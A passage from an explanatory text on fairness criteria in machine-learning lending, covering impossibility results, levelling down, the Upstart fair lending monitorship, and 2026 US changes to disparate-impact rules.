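PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Dividing the share of accepted people with Y = 0 by the share with Y = 1 gives

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (FPR × (1 − p)) / (TPR × p)

and solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's formula:

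FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the classifier accepts nobody with Y = 0. In the COMPAS data, where 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, equal PPVs and TPRs would make the FPR for black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants.

As an example, suppose two groups have base rates of 31% and 11%, close to those of men and women in the Adult dataset, and that both have a TPR of 0.6 and a PPV of 0.7.

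| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 31% | Base rate 11% |
|---|---|---|
| People with Y = 1 | 310 | 110 |
| Accepted, with Y = 1 | 186 | 66 |
| Accepted, with Y = 0 | 80 | 28 |
| People with Y = 0 | 690 | 890 |
| FPR | 0.116 | 0.032 |

Equality of opportunity and predictive parity both hold here, as in the lending table at the start, but equalized odds fails because the FPR is more than three times as high in one group as in the other. If the FPR were 0.116 in both groups, the PPV in the second group would fall to 39%. Equalized odds therefore conflicts with predictive parity, while equality of opportunity alone does not.

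The escape depends on how well the model separates qualified from unqualified people. To reach the numbers in the table, it has to accept 60% of the second group's qualified people and only 3.2% of the rest. If its ROC curve for that group doesn't reach that point, the developer has to lower the TPR in both groups or settle for a lower PPV in one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of decisions. They considered three conditions, which are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with Y = 1, and the same average score in both groups among people with Y = 0. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

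A short calculation shows why. Let u be the average score of a group's people with Y = 1 and v the average score of those with Y = 0. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p × u + (1 − p) × v = p, which gives v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u)

If u and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two special cases. They don't recommend which condition to drop.

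### Meeting several criteria approximately

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) relax it in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. They propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, such as 5 percentage points. This tolerance is the ε of constrained training. They argue that choosing the weights forces an agency to state how much worse it considers one type of error than the other.

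Jiang and Dobriban tested how much accuracy a developer loses by meeting several criteria at once. They adjusted the decisions of a small neural network to keep the gaps between groups in acceptance rate, TPR, FPR and PPV within 5 points each. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%, which removed about half the model's advantage over always predicting the same outcome. On census income data with five groups, it fell from 79% to 69%. The PPV gap still averaged 7 points on new data in both cases. A version that chose its settings using the test labels reached only 62% and 69%, so a better search over the same scores could hardly have improved the results.

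In one of their comparisons, on the census data, a method that aimed to keep the TPR gap within 10 points lost no accuracy, but the PPV gap widened from 23 to 31 points. Controlling only TPRs can therefore move a real classifier further from predictive parity, even though equality of opportunity and predictive parity are compatible in theory.

### When people respond to the rule

The impossibility results treat base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people as choosing their behaviour in response to how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. For example, more people may comply if the fine is larger. The base rate then depends partly on the institution's policy.

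Their solution has two stages. The institution first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same TPR and FPR. It then adjusts the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until both groups behave alike and their base rates match. Chouldechova's formula then gives equal PPVs, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold.

The drawback is that the same decision may carry a different penalty or reward depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income. They show that the institution can avoid this difference in some circumstances, but not in general. The result is theoretical and applies best to labels that people control. For example, a better reward for repaying would do little to prevent defaults caused by job loss.

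### What a loan does to the borrower

The choice of criterion can also depend on what happens after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, and examines how each lending rule changes a group's average score.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a person's credit score and default takes away 100. A loan then raises the person's expected score if their chance of repaying is above two thirds, while the lender in the credit study needs 82%. Someone with a 75% chance would gain 12.5 points on average from a loan the lender would rather refuse, while someone with a 50% chance would lose 25. Lowering group 1's threshold from 82% to 67% therefore helps the group, but lowering it further reduces the gain. If the threshold falls far enough, the group's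 average score ends up lower than if nobody had received a loan.

Liu and colleagues proved several results in this model:

- A lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, provided the lender is stricter than the borrower's own break-even point.
- Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise, preserve or lower the disadvantaged group's average. The risk of too many loans is greatest when the group is small, because its defaults then cost the lender little compared with changing the rule for everyone else.
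- If the groups' scores have the same shape and differ only in their average, equality of opportunity can help in cases where demographic parity does harm.
- If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, both criteria do good in a wider range of cases.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also studies a penalty in place of a strict constraint, with the same conclusions. As the penalty weight λ grows, the lender moves from the most profitable rule towards full equality, so an intermediate λ might put the lender's threshold near the one that helps the group most.

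The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged. It also needs a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers. With such an estimate, Liu and colleagues would drop the fairness criterion and maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement directly, within a limit on lost profit.

### Closing the gap from above

Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens when the group has a lower acceptance rate but a higher true positive rate than the other group, which can occur if there is a lot of inequality within the disadvantaged group.

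Suppose group 1 has 20 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 80 with a 5% chance, while group 0 has 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. A lender that accepts anyone with at least an 82% chance of repaying accepts 20% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. But it accepts 19 of group 1's 23 expected repayers, a true positive rate (TPR) of 83%, and only 45 of group 0's 75, a TPR of 60%. Lending to more people in group 0 would lose money, so the most profitable way to equalise the TPRs is to reject about five of the 20 safest applicants in group 1, the poorer group, and accept nobody new in group 0.

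This is levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-off side worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked in the 1990s how equality could be an improvement if it benefits nobody. The rule that minimises error plus gap also involves some levelling down. In the Adult example, it raised the men's threshold as well as lowering the women's. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports that some constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

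A fairness loss that measures only the gap can't tell the two directions apart. A developer who objects to levelling down can penalise low TPRs instead. With P₀ and P₁ as the mean predicted probabilities of qualified people in each group, one such term is

R = max(0, t − P₀)² + max(0, t − P₁)²

where t is a floor such as 0.75. The term is zero once both groups reach the floor, and it never rewards lowering anyone's score. It doesn't guarantee equality, since one group may be far above the floor.

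Levelling down is harder to avoid when a programme has a fixed number of places, because giving a place to somebody in group 1 means taking it from somebody else. The objection to levelling down is also weaker in this case, because another person benefits.

### Whether the name fits

Philosophers use "equality of opportunity" for several ideas. The most modest is that positions should be open to everyone and go to the best qualified. A single threshold on accurate probabilities comes closer to this than equal TPRs, which can require a different standard for each group. Wu and colleagues call this objection "latent affirmative action". Hardt and colleagues accept a version of that description but defend equalising TPRs because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker.

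In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The machine learning criterion requires less, because it applies only after family wealth and schooling have helped to decide who has Y = 1. The lender in the table at the start meets it even if worse schools explain why fewer people in group 1 would repay.

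The economist John Roemer separates circumstances, for which people are not responsible, from effort, which he measures by comparing people with others in the same circumstances. A lender that treated group membership as a circumstance and rank within the group as effort would accept the same top share of each group. This is demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues designed their equality of opportunity criterion to replace.

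Equality of opportunity in machine learning is therefore narrower than its name suggests. It protects people who are already qualified from being rejected more often because of their group, and only on average. A lender can have equal TPRs for men and women while rejecting most qualified women from one religious minority. Checking every combination of groups soon becomes impossible. Wu and colleagues mention surveys with 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin, or 840 combinations. A lender with records of 10,000 repayers would have an average of about 12 people in each, too few to measure a TPR reliably.

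## How organisations make the trade

US lenders have an established procedure for trading accuracy against fairness. It comes from anti-discrimination law and rarely involves true positive rates. A lender whose model leads it to reject one group more often than another looks for a second model that predicts about as well and narrows the gap in rejection rates. Lawyers call this second model a less discriminatory alternative.

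The legal idea behind the search is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by a US civil rights law firm, sets out three points that together make a model unlawful:

1. The model disproportionately harms a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex.
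2. The model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. Another model would serve the same need with less harm.

In court, the lender has to prove the second point and the person suing has to prove the third. Some lenders go through the same points internally before deploying a model.

### Finding candidates

The usual measure of harm is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Relman Colfax starts a search when the ratio is below 0.90 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This is stricter than the US employment regulator's 0.80 rule of thumb.

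The ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it can conflict with equality of opportunity. The lender in the table at the start has no opportunity gap, but its ratio of 36/54, or 0.67, would still trigger a search.

Approval rates are easier to measure than true positive rates, since a lender can compute them without knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. Relman Colfax doesn't adjust the approval-rate ratio for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate lending criterion may have a less harmful substitute.

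Relman Colfax's team generates candidate models by dropping different combinations of input variables and retraining with different settings, then records each version's accuracy and approval ratios. A fairness loss can also generate candidates, one for each value of λ.

The lender then fixes the accuracy it is willing to lose and looks for the model with the smallest opportunity gap. This reverses the constrained training described earlier, which fixes the gap and maximises accuracy. In the invented grid of λ values above, a lender willing to lose half a point of accuracy would choose λ = 0.01 and leave a gap of 8 points. One willing to lose two points would choose λ = 0.1 and leave a gap of 2 points.

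A lender that wants a higher approval ratio would naturally use a fairness loss for demographic parity. This can widen the opportunity gap, as it did for Liu and colleagues' neural network on the Adult dataset.

Relman Colfax would also reject a candidate model that created a large new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk noticeably less accurately for some groups.

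### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of such a search concerns Upstart, a US company whose machine learning models use information about applicants' education, among other inputs, to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor with access to Upstart's data.

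Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by entrance test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' average income. It also put colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group on a separate scale, so that the two sets of colleges have equal average incomes after scaling. Suppose graduates earn $50,000 on average at the colleges on the separate scale and $60,000 at the others. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its set's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other set whose graduates earn $66,000.

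The monitor found no strong evidence that any single variable acted as a stand-in for race or sex. But the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022, so the monitor searched for alternatives and found two that stood out. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. Upstart keeps the scale confidential.

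| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | better for Black and Hispanic applicants | at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants who take a loan | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

The profit figures rest on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which makes any model with different predictions look worse. The monitor considered that assumption false because all three models had overpredicted defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018.

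### How much accuracy Upstart should give up

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart tests its models by cross-validation, and the error varies from one held-out part of the data to the next. With five parts, the standard error of the average was 10 points. The monitor argued that by launching its model, Upstart had accepted that the error might turn out 10 points higher than the average. A fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the launched model's should therefore be acceptable too.

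Upstart tests the existing model and the alternative on the same parts of the data, at least 15 times, and examines the differences. This method can disagree with the monitor's. In an invented example, the existing model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500 with a standard error of 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is within the monitor's limit. Under Upstart's method, the alternative is clearly less accurate because its error is higher by the same amount on every part.

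Upstart's method is the better way to detect a drop in accuracy, but it is little help in judging whether the drop matters. The existing model is trained for accuracy, so a fairer model will usually score slightly lower, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The monitor warned that lenders with such a strict standard would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model.

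The monitor's limit also has a weakness, because it depends on how much testing the lender does, not on what a point of error costs. With 15 results instead of five, the limit would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, since the 15 results are not independent. Even so, a lender with less data would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

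The monitor also tested whether small losses in accuracy last. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of that data. The test used a simplified version of Upstart's system, covered a single later quarter, and relied on later data to choose the fairer model's variables, so its results are only suggestive.

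Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model, which is a stronger point in its favour. Its extra error therefore seems to come from predicting early repayment, which affects investors' profits but not whether a borrower can afford the loan.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended the method instead of a specific model. The two sides never agreed on the accuracy limit, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the fourth and final report. Upstart argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because lenders and investors would take their money elsewhere if loans underperformed. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

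Upstart did adopt most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and starts a search when a group's ratio falls below 0.90. It also says it has begun using adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first model's output and training reduces them. This is closely related to the fairness losses described earlier. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use it mainly when the ratio is below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it whenever the ratio is below 0.90, but didn't test the technique or verify Upstart's claim that its approach can substantially reduce disparities.

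The final report therefore doesn't establish whether Black applicants' approval ratio improved. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart calling the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

### Using group membership in decisions and in training

US credit law limits which methods a lender can use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. With few exceptions, both prohibit a lender from using a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model. The ban extends to close proxies, variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with the characteristic.

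US lenders therefore generally cannot use separate thresholds for men and women, or for different races, even though these are often the most accurate way to close an opportunity gap. A fairness loss, by contrast, uses A only in training. Relman Colfax's search relied on the same distinction. The monitor estimated applicants' groups to compare models, but no candidate model used a person's group to make a decision.

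The distinction is not sharp, because even the best attribute-blind rule depends on group membership as predicted from other features. In the earlier example, the loss moved weight from income to years at the current address, which favoured group 1. A critic could object that the lender chose its criteria by their effect on a group. The lender could reply that years at the address also predict repayment, and that it chose the less exclusionary of two similarly accurate models.

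In 2026 US regulators moved towards the critic's view. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that it was concerned disparate-impact liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when developing policies, contrary to the Act's purposes. The Federal Trade Commission went further in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. It endorsed Justice Antonin Scalia's argument that making decisions because of their racial outcomes is itself discriminatory. That argument would apply to training as well as to thresholds.

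### The rules in December 2026

The CFPB published its change to Regulation B, which implements ECOA, on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 but now states that ECOA does not. The CFPB reasons that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no wording about effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

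Neutral criteria can still break the rule if they function as proxies that a lender designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Because the rule covers advantaging, an opponent could argue that when a lender uses a fairness loss to approve more of one group's repayers, the model's features become such proxies. The lender could answer that each feature predicts repayment for everybody, and the quoted wording doesn't settle the question.

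Special purpose credit programmes were an exception that let lenders openly consider group membership for people who would otherwise get no loan or worse terms. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed one with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse it. The CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, says lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for such a programme. Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026) reports that on 25 August seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement on these programmes.

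Two lawsuits challenge the change to Regulation B:

- **27 May 2026, District of Columbia:** National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress modelled ECOA on a 1971 employment case about discriminatory effects. The plaintiffs include two firms that test lending models for discrimination, and both say they have lost work because of the rule. One of them, BLDS, was part of the Upstart monitor's team.
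- **29 October 2026, Massachusetts:** The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second case, as described by Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It challenges the changes on disparate impact and special purpose programmes, and a third that narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

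The FTC said in a statement on 7 August 2026 that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination under ECOA. The statement does not override state law.

Disparate impact still matters in US lending. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, which gives mortgage lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The Court has not ruled on whether ECOA does too, and courts have the final word on what a statute means. States can also act, and Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that by early September California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement of anti-discrimination law in lending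 and housing.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which makes bias hard to measure. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex does not count as sensitive data, so a fairness loss across men and women doesn't need this exception.

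Under the 2024 text, most high-risk obligations would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the obligations for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027 at the latest. Providers should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

### Who sets the limits and what they record

US courts and agencies have never said how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness. Older guidance used phrases such as "approximately equally effective". In practice, a lender's own compliance and risk staff decide how large a disparity triggers a search for a fairer model and how much accuracy the lender may lose.

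Relman Colfax reports that some lenders take the second limit from their routine model monitoring. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), a common accuracy measure, is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters whom the model accepts. A lender might keep using a model until its KS on new data is 5% below its KS in development. It could then accept the same loss from a fairer model, such as a fall in KS from 0.40 to 0.38. This limit is easier to defend than one chosen for fairness alone, because a lender that ignores a 5% decline in routine monitoring can't plausibly call the same decline unacceptable when it would help a protected group.

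In 2020, the CFPB required Upstart to notify it before making significant changes to its model and to supply periodic technical and performance reports. Upstart also had to test for adverse impact and for predictive accuracy by group, and to research less discriminatory models.

A lender using a fairness loss should also keep a record of every λ value it tried, with each model's accuracy, approval ratio and opportunity gap. Without the results for the rejected models, nobody can later see what the lender gave up or check whether the chosen λ was reasonable.

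### Checking the gap after launch

A model that passes its tests can drift because applicants and the economy change. Relman Colfax recommends regular testing while a model is in use, as well as before each update. A test can also go out of date quickly, as happened in the firm's own search, when Upstart replaced the model before the analysis was complete.

Lenders can monitor the approval ratio immediately, but a single month's figure may be imprecise. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 2,000 applicants in one group and 880 of 2,000 in the other. The ratio is 0.91, just above the 0.90 trigger, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.98. The lender would need to pool several months of data before deciding whether its ratio is above the trigger.

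The opportunity gap takes much longer to measure because Upstart's loans ran for three or five years, and the lender learned only gradually who repaid. Rejected applicants are also missing from the retraining data, so if an earlier model wrongly rejected many people in one group, the next model's measured accuracy won't reveal the mistake.

Upstart also checks whether its model overpredicts default for a protected group. This check uses outcomes only for approved borrowers, so Upstart doesn't have to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But a model can predict default equally well for two groups and still have an opportunity gap, as the infra-marginality example showed.

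Monitoring only the model can also miss a disparity that begins before people apply. If advertising reaches few people from a disadvantaged group, or only its safest borrowers, the approval ratio may look acceptable because the others never applied. Relman Colfax therefore recommends also checking marketing and later steps, such as manual overrides.

### When nobody recorded the group

US mortgage lenders collect applicants' own reports of their race and sex, but no similar reporting system exists for personal loans, car loans or credit cards. A lender that wants to measure a gap between groups in those products usually has to estimate each person's group. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. The FTC criticises it, citing a complaint about "high error rates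 for racial minorities".

Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. Of the people it labels as group 1, 80% really belong to it, and 5% of those it labels as group 0 actually belong to group 1. The measured approval rates are:

- labelled group 1: 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 50% = 34%
- labelled group 0: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 50% = 49%

The gap appears to be 15 points instead of 20, three quarters of its true size.

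A fairness loss on mean scores still works well despite mistakes of this kind. If the same error rates hold among qualified people, the estimated difference in their average features, d, is also three quarters of its true size but points in the same direction. The squared penalty is then 0.75² ≈ 0.56 times its correct size, so the lender can get the same model by multiplying λ by about 1.8.

This works only if, within each group, the mistakes are unrelated to the applicants' features. With addresses they probably are related. Suppose the method identifies only half of group 1, mostly people in segregated neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 20% of them and 40% of the other half. Suppose also that group 0 is four times as large and correctly labelled, and that the lender approves 50% of it. The measured rates are then 20% and 49%, a gap of 29 points, although the true gap is 20. The estimated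 d partly reflects the difference between neighbourhoods, and changing λ cannot correct its direction.

Where the law allows, a lender can check for this by asking a sample of customers to report their group and comparing the answers with the estimates. For small groups, the estimates may be too poor to use. The Upstart monitor left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants for this reason, so its search could not show whether the model treated them worse.
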